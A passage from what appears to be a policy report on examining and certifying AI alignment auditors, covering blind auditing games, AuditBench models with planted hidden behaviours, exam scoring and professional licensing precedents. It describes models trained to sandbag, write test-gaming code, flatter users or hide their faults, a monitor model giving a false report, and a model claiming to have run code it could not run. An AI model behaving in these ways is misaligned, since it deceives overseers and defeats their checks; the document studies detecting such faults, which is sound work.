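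The auditors' stated confidence was no more useful. The researchers measured it with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for sabotage, 0 for none), so lower is better. The auditors averaged 0.264, slightly worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

An examination has to separate good auditors from bad ones, and it is not clear that this one did. Among the 14 people who completed at least three audits, average Brier scores ranged from 0.184 to 0.388, but each person did so few audits that much of that range could be luck. Auditors did not clearly improve with practice, although they learned the right answer after every audit. Those with more machine-learning experience did not clearly do better either, but only 15 people supplied usable information about their experience. The researchers think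 that auditors with more experience of AI safety research might do significantly better, which this experiment does not rule out.

A team of auditors may also do better than its members' individual scores suggest. When the researchers gave half credit for partial answers, a single audit earned 22% on average, and the best answers from two audits of the same record earned 34%. The 34% figure assumes that someone could tell which answers were right.

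### Making the test repeatable

People cannot play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer the second time. Anthropic's researchers avoided this problem by using AI agents, which they introduced in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* in July 2025. An agent that investigates models solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, and combining the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42%. A second agent built tests for particular behaviours, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the transcripts.

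One auditing game is not enough to judge an auditor, human or AI. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter the user, invent citations about AI safety or quietly favour Russia's geopolitical interests. Others write code that passes the given tests without solving the problem. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then used two kinds of further training to stop the models from admitting to the behaviour.

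An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool. One tool intended to make models more honest reduced the agent's success rate to 22.3%, partly because models produced confessions to faults they did not have, which misled it. Candidates may also follow false leads when using unfamiliar tools, so examiners should let them practise beforehand.

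The agent's success also depended on how the researchers planted a behaviour. Averaged across tools, its success rate was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, even though both types had the same 14 behaviours. Examiners could write easier and harder versions of one question by planting the same behaviour in different ways.

*AuditBench* would need changes before it could test people. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, so it cannot measure false alarms on clean models. It also allows ten guesses, which is too many, because a developer who received such a list could waste weeks investigating nine wrong guesses.

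New tools can make existing test models easier to audit. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that gets a model to describe its own learned behaviour. An agent using it succeeded on 59% of *AuditBench* attempts. They reported 53% for the best earlier tool, but the benchmark's own figure is 58.0%, so the improvement may be very small. They also tried the add-on on the UK institute's two sandbagging models, which described something like sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models with other faults. This evidence is too weak to establish that a model is sandbagging, but it is a useful clue to a fault that a skilled team had failed to detect.

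Examiners also have to check that a planted fault is there. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models for their documented behaviour, and only seven passed. These were smaller versions of the main models, and the check may have been stricter than the original one. Even so, an examiner who skipped this step could fail a candidate for missing a fault that hardly ever appears.

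### What if AI agents do better than people?

In the experiment with research records, the strongest AI models scored higher than the human auditors, even though the models could not run experiments. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues gave half credit for partial answers and scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 37%, GPT-6 Astra at 33%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 32% and the people at 22%. The margins of error are just wide enough that there may be no real difference between the models and the people. The people could also use only AI tools released by 1 June 2026, which excluded Fable 5.1 and Astra.

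Each human auditor in the main part of the experiment received two audits written by Claude Opus 4.8. On the most important faults, a single AI audit scored 28% on average, and the human auditors scored 25%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the people improved on the AI audits, which is awkward for anyone planning to certify human auditors.

Certifying people would be easy to justify if AI agents did badly at these tasks, because only people could do the work. But if agents do well, a candidate could pass by submitting an agent's report, and the certificate would show only that the candidate had access to an agent.

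The examiners could deal with this by giving every candidate the same report from an agent and scoring how much each candidate improves on it. Bowman would have done very well, since the agent's summary exposed one saboteur and he found three. Many of the 25 auditors might have scored close to zero.

People may keep an advantage on some faults for a while. In the records experiment, human auditors fully identified one fault that every AI model missed completely, while Sol found two that no person had noticed. If candidates eventually stop adding anything to the agents' reports, examiners should drop the search for faults from the exam and test only whether candidates can supervise the agents.

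### A sample practical examination

A practical exam based on these games could have 15 cases: 12 models and three sets of test records. Ten cases would each contain one serious planted fault and five would contain none, but candidates would not know these numbers. Some of the clean models would have harmless oddities, as in the UK institute's game.

Candidates have 16 hours over two days, the same AI agent and tools, and $500 of computing. A fixed computing budget probably would not hold good candidates back much. In the records experiment, people who spent more on experiments did only slightly better at finding the important faults. This is weak evidence, because they chose how much to spend.

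For each case, the candidate reports the estimated probability of a serious fault, describes at most one fault with the evidence for it, and lists what remains untested. A probability of 50% or more counts as flagging the case. The marks for confidence are 15 × (1 − *B*/0.25), or zero if that is negative, where *B* is the candidate's Brier score.

Suppose three candidates write equally clear reports:

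| | Available | Careful candidate | Suspicious candidate | Trusting candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults correctly described (5 marks each) | 50 | 35 | 40 | 10 |
| Clean cases not flagged (4 marks each) | 20 | 16 | 0 | 20 |
| Stated confidence | 15 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence and limits in the report | 15 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| **Total** | **100** | **68** | **51** | **41** |

The careful candidate finds seven faults and gives each of those cases a 90% chance of being faulty. This candidate gives 30% to the three faulty cases they miss, 20% to four clean cases and 70% to a fifth clean case, a false alarm, for a Brier score of 0.146. The suspicious candidate finds eight faults but gives every case 90%, for a Brier score of 0.277, and would have delayed five sound models in a real audit. The trusting candidate finds two faults, gives those cases 90% and every other case 10%, for a Brier score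 of 0.437.

Taylor and colleagues used a stricter rule. To win outright, their auditors had to give every sandbagger at least 90% and every clean model at most 50%, and support each accusation with evidence that a referee scored at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. This rule is sensible for testing a method but too harsh for an exam, because a candidate with a 90% chance of judging each of 15 cases correctly would get all of them right only 21% of the time.

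The clarity score is worth copying, however. One examiner could check the faults a candidate reports against the answer key, while a second, who has not seen the key, judges whether the evidence is convincing. A candidate who guesses correctly but cannot explain why would then lose marks.

### How much ten faults can show

The careful candidate found 7 of 10 faults, but might have done better or worse with another ten. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true detection rate. If *p* is the share found, *n* is the number of faults and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

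[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Faults found | Share found | 95% range for the true detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 28 of 40 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |

With only ten planted faults, examiners cannot reliably tell whether an auditor usually misses most faults or almost none. If the pass mark were seven, an auditor who finds half of all faults in the long run would pass 17% of the time, and one who finds 80% would fail 12% of the time. With 40 faults and a pass mark of 28, these error rates would fall to about 1% and 4%.

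The estimate of the false alarm rate is even less precise, since one false alarm in five clean cases is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 62%. The rate matters because serious faults should be much rarer in real work than in an examination. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of research records were sabotaged and their auditors performed as they did in the experiment, fewer than 2% of flagged records would be sabotaged.

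More cases would help, and they could be short. After 30 minutes, auditors in the records experiment had fully identified 14% of the planted faults they encountered, and after 90 minutes, 17%. An examination with 40 faulty cases and 20 clean ones, at half an hour each, would take 30 hours, which candidates could spread over several sittings. But short cases would favour people who work quickly.

The formula also ignores that some faults are harder to find than others. Using only chat, the *AuditBench* agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Two equally skilled candidates could get very different marks if they were given different faults to find. Examiners would have to measure each fault's difficulty in trials and give every candidate a similar mix of easy and hard faults.

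### Laboratories, fingerprints and hacking

Medical laboratories have been tested on small numbers of specimens for decades. American federal rules require them to analyse specimens whose contents the test organisers know, usually five at a time, three times a year. For most tests, a laboratory must get at least four of the five right. A laboratory that is right only 80% of the time would pass a single round about 74% of the time, so one pass is weak evidence and the scheme relies on repeated rounds. Because the scheme tests the laboratory as a whole, it is a closer model for accrediting audit firms than for certifying people.

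Fingerprint examiners have taken much larger tests. In a 2011 study, Ulery and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. They wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons between prints from different people, and wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same person. The auditors of research records raised false alarms in 35% of their audits of clean records. But fingerprint examiners have an easier task, because they know exactly what they are looking for and can call a comparison inconclusive.

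People who know they are taking a test may also be more careful than usual. The Houston Forensic Science Center therefore slips mock cases into its analysts' ordinary work. A regulator could similarly send an audit firm a model with a planted fault under a real developer's name, with the developer's help and the firm's general consent. This would test how careful auditors are when they don't know they are being tested, which a scheduled examination can't do.

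Security testers already take practical exams like the sample one. OffSec, a training company, gives candidates for its OSCP certificate just under 24 hours to break into a set of machines and another 24 to write a report. They need 70 points out of 100 to pass. OffSec does not publish a pass rate, so outsiders cannot tell how selective the exam is.

The OSCP shows that a company can run a long practical exam remotely for many candidates. But false alarms are rare in that exam, because a candidate who gets into a machine has proved that the weakness exists. In an AI audit, a model's strange answer may be a sign of a hidden aim, an ordinary mistake or a harmless habit, and much of the auditor's work is telling these apart.

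### Realism, leaks and cost

Planted faults may not resemble natural ones. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave clear traces inside a model, which would make a planted fault easier to find than one that developed gradually. Taylor and colleagues think their sandbaggers could be harder to catch than natural ones, because the models did not need to reason about their strategy in writing. An examination that uses planted faults could therefore be too easy or too hard, and nobody yet knows which.

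Examiners could include some faults that arose naturally. Kane and colleagues studied two in publicly available models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it could not have run, and Gemma 3 27B produces distressed-sounding answers, but only after several turns of conversation. Both faults are hard to trigger with ordinary prompts, but researchers have already published them, so well-read candidates would recognise them.

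A natural model or a supposedly clean one may also have faults that the examiners don't know about. One of the benign models in Anthropic's saboteur game gave a clearly false report when acting as a monitor. A candidate who found something like this should get credit, so the scheme would need an appeals process in which candidates could reproduce their findings.

Test models will leak. Anyone can download the *AuditBench* models and the rebuilt Marks model and read what is wrong with them. Candidates may also remember cases and describe them to friends, and an AI assistant trained on the published papers may supply the answers. Examiners would need a large secret collection of test models, which candidates could access only through supervised machines, and new cases at every sitting.

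A copy of an old test case can be much harder than the original. Marks and colleagues got their model to reveal information about reward-model biases in 11.4% of samples by having it continue a third-person description of an assistant. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found that this technique essentially never worked on the rebuilt version. The two models had almost the same planted fault, but treating them as equally difficult in an exam would have been unfair to the candidates given the rebuilt one.

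Test cases built from models with planted behaviours cost much less than those built from research records. For each behaviour, *AuditBench* used AI to generate thousands of conversations or about 40,000 short documents, then trained small add-ons to an existing model. A certification body could afford that, and would probably spend most of the money checking the results. Research records cost more because an expert had to carry out each project from start to finish, which took days or weeks. A small scheme might afford only a few new sets of records a year, and could share them with schemes in other countries.

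Testing candidates on a model with planted faults also cannot show whether they can judge a company's governance. To test that, examiners could create a fictional company with release checklists, messages and meeting notes, and hire actors to play its staff. For example, a checklist might show that the head of safety approved a release on Tuesday, while a message shows that she did not receive the worst test result until Thursday. A good candidate would notice the dates and ask her about them. But an actor has no job at the company to lose and no colleagues there to protect, and a candidate who questions one confidently for an hour may still back down when a real client objects to a finding.

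## Should the examination come before or after supervised practice?

A certification body with a good examination still has to decide when candidates may take it, and whether graded work could replace it.

| Order | What it guards against best | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Examination, then supervised work | Untrained people near sensitive systems; years of training that end in failure | People who know the material but lack judgement |
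| Supervised work, then examination | Book knowledge without judgement | Candidates who learn after years that they cannot pass |
| Knowledge test, supervised work, practical test | Some of each of these | Two examinations to build and keep current |
| Graded supervised work | Examinations that do not resemble the job | Supervisors who pass everyone; too few supervisors and graders |

Older professions use all of these orders, and some have changed from one to another.

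| | Early test | Supervised work | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| American engineers | Fundamentals examination, usually around graduation | Four years of experience | Professional examination, which many states now allow at any time after the first |
| American doctors | Two licensing examinations, usually during medical school | Residency of three years or more | A third licensing examination, then a specialty examination |
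| American accountants | CPA examination, before, during or after the work | Usually one year | None |
| Oregon lawyers who choose the portfolio route | None after law school, apart from an ethics test that they can replace with a journal | At least 675 hours | Examiners grade the work in at least two rounds |

### Examination first

The best reason to test people before they work on a real audit is that a trainee evaluator who starts an AI agent in a badly sealed environment may cause a break-in before the supervisor has looked at anything. A junior accountant's mistake, by contrast, usually sits in a file until someone reviews it. The accidents of 2026 made the case for testing first much stronger.

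Candidates who fail early also lose less time. Suppose 100 people begin a two-year apprenticeship and 30 of them never pass the examination at the end. Those 30 have spent a combined 60 years working towards a certificate they will not get. They may have done useful work in that time, but with an examination at entry, many of them would have learned in a day or two that they were likely to fail.

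An open examination also helps people without connections. If newcomers have to find a supervisor before they can take any test, a few employers decide who enters the profession.

If the examination comes before supervised practice, a written test can pass candidates who have learned the right answers but, having never seen an audit, don't know when to apply them. A practical test may reject people who would have learned the skill after three months on the job.

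American engineering boards have the most useful evidence on whether people can pass the examination early. Engineers traditionally took a fundamentals examination, worked for four years, and then took the professional engineer (PE) examination. In 2005 Nevada became the first state to let them take the PE examination at any time after the fundamentals examination, though they still needed four years of experience to get a licence. Nevada's board hoped that more graduates would become licensed if they could take the PE examination before settling into jobs that did not require a licence.

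*A Matter of Timing* (Kaplan-Leiserson, 2013) describes the scepticism Nevada faced. Some of the people who prepared the examination questions were certain nobody could pass without experience. David James, an engineer who advised the Nevada board, then compared the pass rates of first-time candidates over 16 sittings.

| | Less than four years' experience | Four years or more |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 51% | 50% |
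| Civil engineers | 50% | 45% |
| Other engineers | 52% | 58% |

James tried three statistical methods, and none found a significant difference in any row.

These figures compare two groups under the new rule, not similar candidates before and after the change, and candidates chose when to take the examination. Most Nevada candidates waited at least two years, so many of the "early" ones had a fair amount of experience.

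Self-selection could easily hide a real benefit from waiting. Suppose waiting four years raises a strong candidate's chance of passing from 60% to 70% and a weak candidate's from 30% to 40%. If two-thirds of those who take the examination early are strong, but only one-third of those who wait are, both groups will have a 50% pass rate.

Forgetting could also hide the benefit of practice. The Nevada board's executive director thought the examination was mostly theory and became harder to pass in the years after graduation. An engineer might therefore forget calculus about as fast as they gain judgement.

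In 2010, NCEES, the national council that writes the examination, published an analysis that showed higher pass rates after four years of experience. James reanalysed the data and found no significant difference. Patty Mamola of the Nevada board, who later became the council's president, objected that NCEES had compared early candidates in Nevada with a national average, although Nevada's pass rates are usually below that average. A later article from the National Society of Professional Engineers reports that first-time candidates with four to five years' experience passed most often, and that the examination is still aimed at an engineer with four years' experience.

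NCEES nevertheless voted in 2013 to drop the waiting rule from the model law it recommends to states. NSPE reports that Kentucky changed its rule that October to get more engineers licensed, and that its board's director expected the number of candidates to triple at first. Washington State has now also separated the examination from experience, according to *Exam Changes Coming*, a notice from its engineering board, BRPELS. The boards could let engineers sit the examination earlier at little risk to the public because, as NSPE notes, the model law still requires four years' experience before anyone gets a licence.

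Kaplan-Leiserson cites Craig Musselman, a former member of New Hampshire's engineering board, who explains that much of the civil engineering examination resembles problems students solve at university. In control systems, he says, engineers learn much of the content at work, so waiting might make more sense. An AI auditing examination would contain both kinds of material. A graduate can work out what 60 clean runs rule out as well as a veteran can, and perhaps better. Deciding whether a developer has left something out of a set of transcripts is more like the control systems material, which people learn at work.

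### Supervised work first

Some auditing skills are hard to imagine before doing the job. Someone who has mistaken an agent's name for a project stage, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI, will read an examination question about incomplete records differently from someone who has only read about them. Examiners can also set harder and more realistic problems when they know every candidate has worked on real audits.

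In California, people can still become lawyers without attending law school, by studying in a lawyer's office or a judge's chambers for at least 18 hours a week over four years before taking the bar examination. The Los Angeles Times' *How to Become a Lawyer Without Law School in California* (2026) reports that 295 people are on the programme. Washington State has a similar four-year apprenticeship.

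California also requires these four-year apprentices to pass a first-year examination, largely to stop people from spending several more years on training they are unlikely to finish. The comparison with AI auditing is loose because the apprenticeship replaces law school as well as early practice, whereas many trainee AI auditors will already have a degree in machine learning or experience in an audit firm.

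The obvious drawback of putting the examination last is that some candidates fail after supervisors have already spent time training them. In Pampena (2026, in *New Pathways to Practice*), an Oregon lawyer estimates that supervising one trainee was like carrying one and a half times her normal caseload. If supervising an AI auditor took the same effort for two years, the 30 people who failed in the earlier example would have taken 30 years of experienced auditors' time. This is one lawyer's estimate, and she found that the load became lighter as the trainee improved. But experienced AI auditors are so scarce that losing even half that time would matter.

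Requiring a supervisor's signature before the examination could also teach auditors a bad habit, because a trainee who thinks the supervisor went easy on a client may keep quiet until the form is signed.

Finally, examiners may find it harder to fail people who have already spent two years in supervised practice, particularly if employers are short of staff and complain about the pass rate. An early examination would put less pressure on examiners.

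### A knowledge test early and a practical test late

Trainee doctors in the United States are tested each time they are given more responsibility. Students usually take the first licensing examination, on basic science, around the time they start working with patients full-time, and the second, on clinical knowledge, before they graduate. They then treat patients under supervision as residents, and usually take the third licensing examination during or after the first year of residency. States require one to three years of residency for a full licence, and doctors take the specialty examination around the end of residency.

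An AI auditing scheme could copy this on a smaller scale, setting each part of the examination when candidates could reasonably be expected to pass it. Trainees would take a short written exam on statistics, containment, confidentiality and conflicts of interest before joining an audit. After some months of supervised work, they would take a practical test with planted faults and a fictional company's records.

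Suppose 100 people apply, 80 pass the first exam, and 70% of those pass the practical exam after supervised work. Then 56 people qualify, 20 fail before the supervised work and 24 fail after it. If both exams came at the end, the same 44 people would fail, but all of them would have done the supervised work first.

There is some evidence that moving a test earlier changes how people learn. In 2014 the American Board of Anesthesiology began holding part of its written examination at the end of the second year of a four-year residency. Before that, it had examined doctors only after they finished. Zhou and colleagues found in 2018 that after this change, trainees' scores on a separate yearly knowledge test rose faster than those of earlier trainees, probably because people study harder for a test that can hold them back. The finding is about knowledge and does not show that these doctors gave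 better anaesthetics.

Trainee chartered accountants in England and Wales take examinations throughout their supervised practice. Their training agreement usually lasts about three years and includes at least 450 days of practical work. They take the final case study in the last year.

American accountants have more freedom over the order. They can take the four-part CPA examination before, during or after the year of experience that most states require. A licensed accountant confirms that the work took place, but no outside examiner grades it, so the examination has to be the main safeguard against weak candidates. In many states, the year need not include any auditing. California therefore requires 500 hours of work on audits and similar engagements before an accountant may sign an audit report. An AI auditing scheme could similarly let everyone take the same examination whenever it suits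 them, but allow only people with enough supervised hours on frontier systems to sign a conclusion about such a system.

None of these professions has compared its order with another by randomly assigning trainees to each. Thousands of teaching hospitals also support medicine's stages with staff, money and established habits, while AI auditing has a few organisations with a few dozen people each. A new scheme might struggle to build one good examination, let alone two. If it spent too little on the first, almost everyone could pass, and candidates would be paying a fee for an examination that protected nobody.

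### Grading the work in place of an examination

Oregon has gone furthest in replacing the bar examination. Its Supreme Court approved the Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination in November 2023, and the program opened to people who graduated from law school in May 2024.

In Oregon, an applicant first finds an employer and a supervising lawyer. The state bar then issues a provisional licence, and the trainee does at least 675 hours of legal work. Oregon State Bar's *Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE) Handbook for Provisional Licensees* (2026) lists the portfolio's contents, including eight pieces of written work, two interactions with clients and two demonstrations of negotiating skill. Trainees must submit some of this work once they pass the halfway point, so they get feedback before the end.

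The state bar's examiners, not the supervisor, decide whether the work is good enough. Under the Oregon State Bar's *Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE) Regulations for Portfolio Submission and Grading* (2025), they first practise on sample work so that they mark to the same standard. If possible, at least two of them grade each piece of writing, using published marking guides. The bar considers conflicts of interest when it assigns the work.

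A graded portfolio is the best answer to the worry about supervisors who pass everyone, because strangers have to read the trainee's work however much the supervisor praises it. According to notes on the draft rules from the Oregon State Bar, the drafters came to see the portfolio as at least as important as the hours, and chose the programme's name accordingly. The medical evidence also supports outside grading, since examination scores predicted patients' deaths better than training programmes' own ratings did.

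Oregon also requires trainees who base a piece of writing on a template or an AI draft to submit the relevant parts of the source, so that graders can compare the two. The same rule would suit AI auditors, who increasingly start from a report written by an AI agent. An examiner could compare the agent's version with the trainee's and see which errors the trainee caught.

One weakness is that graders see only the pieces trainees choose to submit, which a supervisor may have improved. Another is that people whose work falls short can submit more until they meet each requirement, according to Oregon State Bar's *SPPE Home*. A trainee whose written work met the standard only 30% of the time and never improved would still eventually collect the eight acceptable pieces, after about 27 attempts on average.

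The route has also been slower than people expected. In 2023 Fortune calculated that a junior lawyer working ten-hour days could finish the required hours in roughly three months. In the first year, nobody qualified in under seven months, and the average was 11. The delays came from waiting for suitable work and for grading sessions, which were about three months apart, rather than from the hours. In autumn 2025 the Oregon State Bar warned that it had received too many submissions to check them for small errors in advance, and that anyone whose work it sent back would have to wait for the first session of 2026.

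The programme is still small. Oregon State Bar's *Justice for the People*, its report on 2025, counts 49 lawyers who qualified by portfolio that year and 311 who qualified through the bar examination. The Bar Examiner puts the first figure at 44. The bar had registered 211 supervisors by then, nominally enough for every trainee, but it keeps no directory of lawyers who want a trainee, and people rely on their law schools and contacts to find one.

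It is too early to say whether these lawyers serve clients better or worse than others. The first of them qualified less than two years before the end of 2026. They also chose the route, so they may differ from other lawyers in ways that have nothing to do with their training. The trainee in Pampena's article had failed the bar examination during a family crisis and could not afford months off to retake it. Other people may choose the portfolio because they already have a job offer, which suggests that an employer thinks well of them. Pass rates can't be compared either, because a portfolio trainee who keeps resubmitting never formally fails, whereas 74.5% of candidates passed Oregon's bar examination in July 2025, according to Oregon State Bar's *Exam Results* (2025).

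A portfolio is also harder than an examination to get recognized elsewhere. The Oregon handbook warns that 14 states admit experienced lawyers from other states only if they have passed a written bar examination, and nobody has yet tested whether the portfolio meets that requirement. This could be a serious drawback for AI auditors, who work for developers and regulators in several countries. A regulator in Brussels can more easily look up what an examination covers than judge 12 pieces of redacted work graded in California.

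Law360's *New Mexico Joins States With Alternative Atty License Paths* (2026) reports that trainees on New Mexico's alternative path to a law license will have 12 months to complete 675 hours, and that their portfolios might include supervisors' evaluations of their work in court and with clients. Graders could then learn about work that leaves no document, such as an interview, but they would also have to rely on supervisors in some of the ways that Oregon avoided.

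### Who supervises the first trainees?

Whether the examination comes before or after supervised practice, the first supervisors will not hold the certificate. This is normal for a new profession, but few people know both the technical and auditing sides of this one.

One solution is to give each trainee two supervisors, one for tests and one for records and evidence. Oregon similarly lets a trainee work for two employers if each has a qualified supervisor and the supervisors coordinate. An accounting firm and a nonprofit evaluator could share trainees this way, and Brundage and colleagues already expect people to learn on the job in teams drawn from several organisations.

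The scheme would still need a reason to trust the supervisors. Reputation is weak evidence, since people with more machine-learning experience did not clearly do better at finding sabotage in research records. It would be better to have the first supervisors take the practical examination while it is still being trialled. The examiners need trial candidates anyway, and a supervisor who misses eight out of ten planted faults probably should not teach others to find them. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking auditors by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. A scheme could do this for one past audit by each proposed supervisor, if the developer agreed.

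The few people who supervise trainees would also have to write the exam questions and set the passing score. They would struggle to judge their own trainees fairly, and ISO's draft standard would bar them from deciding whether to certify those trainees. A scheme with only 20 founding auditors could split them into two groups and have each group write the cases for the other's trainees and grade those trainees.

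Supervision would take these people away from audits. Oregon advises against supervising more than two trainees at once. If ten people at an organisation as small as METR each took one trainee and found it as demanding as the Oregon lawyer did, the organisation would lose roughly five people's work until the trainees became useful. It might accept this if it expected to hire the trainees, but it would have less reason to if they were likely to leave for an AI company or a larger audit firm.

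### When is grandfathering defensible?

American emergency medicine faced this problem when it became a specialty. Its board began examining doctors in 1980, when few had completed a residency in the subject, so until 1988 it accepted 7,000 hours of practice over at least five years instead. These doctors still had to pass the same examinations as everyone else. Some of those who missed the deadline fought the board in court for about 15 years.

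The board waived the training requirement, which hardly anyone could have met, but kept the test. AI auditing could do the same for people who have already spent years evaluating models. It would be silly to make the head of a national testing institute serve an apprenticeship under someone with less experience, but a two-day test of finding planted faults would still be reasonable, and clients would learn more from the result than from a job title.

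A certificate that requires neither a practical examination nor supervised practice is harder to defend, but a scheme may need one for a while if the examination takes a year or more to build. Illinois will require audits from January 2028. If a scheme required two years of supervised work before its examination and took its first trainees in January 2027, none of them could qualify until January 2029, and other people would have to do the audits for the first year.

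A temporary certificate would be reasonable for the first members of the profession if it expired on a fixed date and the public register showed that the holder had not yet passed the examination. Holders would have to pass before that date to stay certified. Without this requirement, they could spend decades setting a standard that they never had to meet.

A certificate granted without an examination can also be limited in scope. Idaho's engineering board lets engineering faculty with doctorates obtain a restricted licence without an examination, according to NSPE. An AI auditing scheme could similarly recognise a virologist only for assessing biological risks. A grandfathered certificate that covers every kind of audit is much riskier, because the holder has probably done only one or two kinds.

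### What can trainees do, and what can they see?

The limited roles that Brundage and colleagues propose for people without a credential could also give graduate students some income and experience while they study. The proposal does not specify which roles are safe. A sensible criterion is whether a supervisor can find and correct a mistake before it does harm.

| Task | Could an untested trainee do it? | Reason |
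|---|---|---|
| Repeat a published test on a public model | Yes | The supervisor can easily check the result |
| Trace sampled messages to the records they came from | Yes | The supervisor can repeat part of the sample |
| Write tasks for a hacking exercise | Yes, if someone else reviews and runs them | Errors stay on paper until then |
| Start an agent that can use tools | Only after showing that they can check containment | The agent may act before anyone reviews the setup |
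| Interview a company's staff | They could attend and take notes | A badly handled interview is hard to repeat |
| Handle model weights or details of biological weapons | No | Nobody can undo a leak |
| Sign a conclusion | No | Outsiders rely on the signature |

Under this arrangement, an early examination would matter for only some trainees. A trainee could spend six months tracing records without taking a test, but would take one before starting an agent. The developer could also insist on a test before letting a newcomer into the building, even if the certification scheme did not require one.

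Confidential material poses the most awkward problem for supervised practice. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing some information with only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share. Both methods protect the developer, but they could exclude trainees from the most instructive part of the audit, and a trainee who reads only summaries will not learn how much a summary can leave out.

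Oregon's trainee lawyers can see their clients' confidential information because they hold provisional licences. They have taken an oath, have insurance or an exemption from it, and can lose the licence. A trainee AI auditor would usually have only an employment contract. A provisional certificate that the scheme could withdraw for a breach of confidentiality would add a similar safeguard, although an auditor who leaks model weights does more damage than a trainee lawyer who reveals details of a divorce.

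Oregon also has examiners who read work based on confidential files. Trainees remove identifying details first, and work with redaction errors can be returned ungraded. Redaction is easier in a tenancy dispute than in an AI audit, where the technical details that identify the company may also show whether the auditor understood the problem. Graders of AI audit portfolios might have to read the originals on the developer's premises, and developers could object to frequent visits from examiners.

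Training on old cases would avoid some of these problems. A developer might let trainees work through the records of an incident it had already fixed and disclosed, since a leak would do less harm. METR's private report on the OpenAI agents could be excellent teaching material if OpenAI agreed to its use.

Career plans create another problem, especially with graduate students, many of whom hope to work for the companies they would be auditing. Brundage and colleagues raise the same concern about people moving between auditors and developers. They suggest that if a long waiting period would exclude too many experts, recent employees of AI companies could do a specific technical job on an audit but not lead it. Trainees who are applying for jobs at AI companies could work under the same restriction, which is meant to address their ties to those companies rather than their inexperience.

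### Would a long apprenticeship teach outdated methods?

Someone who began a two-year apprenticeship in December 2024 would have started before Marks and colleagues published their blind auditing game. They would be finishing now, when the strongest AI models score higher than human auditors at finding faults in research records. Much of what they learned in their first six months about tools, prompts and benchmarks would now be of little use.

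Apprentices might also have learned judgements that were sound at the time but later became dangerous. An apprentice who joined the UK AI Security Institute when it was giving earlier models open internet access could easily have concluded that this was normal practice.

Brundage and colleagues describe a general version of this problem, in which standards take years to change while AI capabilities change within months. They want the goals of auditing to last and its methods to keep changing. Supervised practice has an advantage here because trainees work on current models, while a written examination is out of date until someone writes new cases. But supervised practice can also become outdated if the apprenticeship is long or the supervisors have stopped learning.

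Some auditing skills stay useful longer than others. Tracing a message back to its source, asking who chose the sample, and refusing to sign an unsupported conclusion would have been useful in 2016 and probably will be in 2036. A trainee needs enough time to practise these skills, but extra months spent mastering one testing tool may add very little.

There is a case for measuring supervised practice by completed tasks instead of years. A scheme could ask for, say, six containment checks, four investigations of a suspicious result and two full audits, with at least half of them in the past year. A fast learner at a busy organisation might finish in eight months. Oregon's experience with trainee lawyers suggests that many people would take longer than planned, because suitable work is not always available when a trainee needs it. The Oregon trainees had particular trouble finding negotiations,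 and an AI auditor could wait a long time for a full audit of a frontier developer.

If people take the examination before two years of supervised practice, part of what they were tested on will be out of date by the time they can work alone. If they take it afterward, it can cover current methods, but only if their supervisors have taught them those methods.

### Facts that would favour one order over another

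The cleanest way for a scheme to study timing among its own candidates would be to choose at random who takes the examination early. This would avoid Nevada's problem, where candidates sorted themselves into groups. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 50% to 60%, the scheme would need nearly 400 people in each group, far more than a new scheme could find.

A certifying body could run a smaller study by giving the same people two versions of the examination, one before they start supervised work and one six months later. If marks have a standard deviation of 10 points and the two marks correlate at 0.7, about 20 people would be enough to detect an average gain of five points. Some of the gain would come from having seen the format before. A comparison group that took both versions without doing audit work in between would show how much.

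If marks on the practical part rose sharply and marks on the knowledge part barely changed, that would favour testing knowledge early and practical skill late. If neither changed, there would be little reason to delay the examination, although the scheme should then check whether its examination measures anything that auditors learn at work. An entry examination would be turning away future auditors if most of the people who failed at the start passed six months later, but it would save them time if nearly all of them failed again.

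The case for grading work without an examination depends on how reliably graders can judge that work. A scheme could have two examiners grade the same portfolios without seeing each other's marks, then compare both sets of marks with the supervisor's opinion. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar check for audits, testing whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If independent graders often disagreed, or if redactions removed the details they needed, a portfolio could not safely replace an examination. If supervisors approved nearly all the work that graders rejected, their approval should carry little weight in any of the four orders.

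Records of how often supervisors stop trainees from starting an unsafe run would help settle whether trainees need a test before supervised practice. If untested trainees had to be stopped much more often than those who had passed a containment test, the test should come first. If the rates were the same, supervisors would be wrong to treat a pass as evidence that a trainee is safer.

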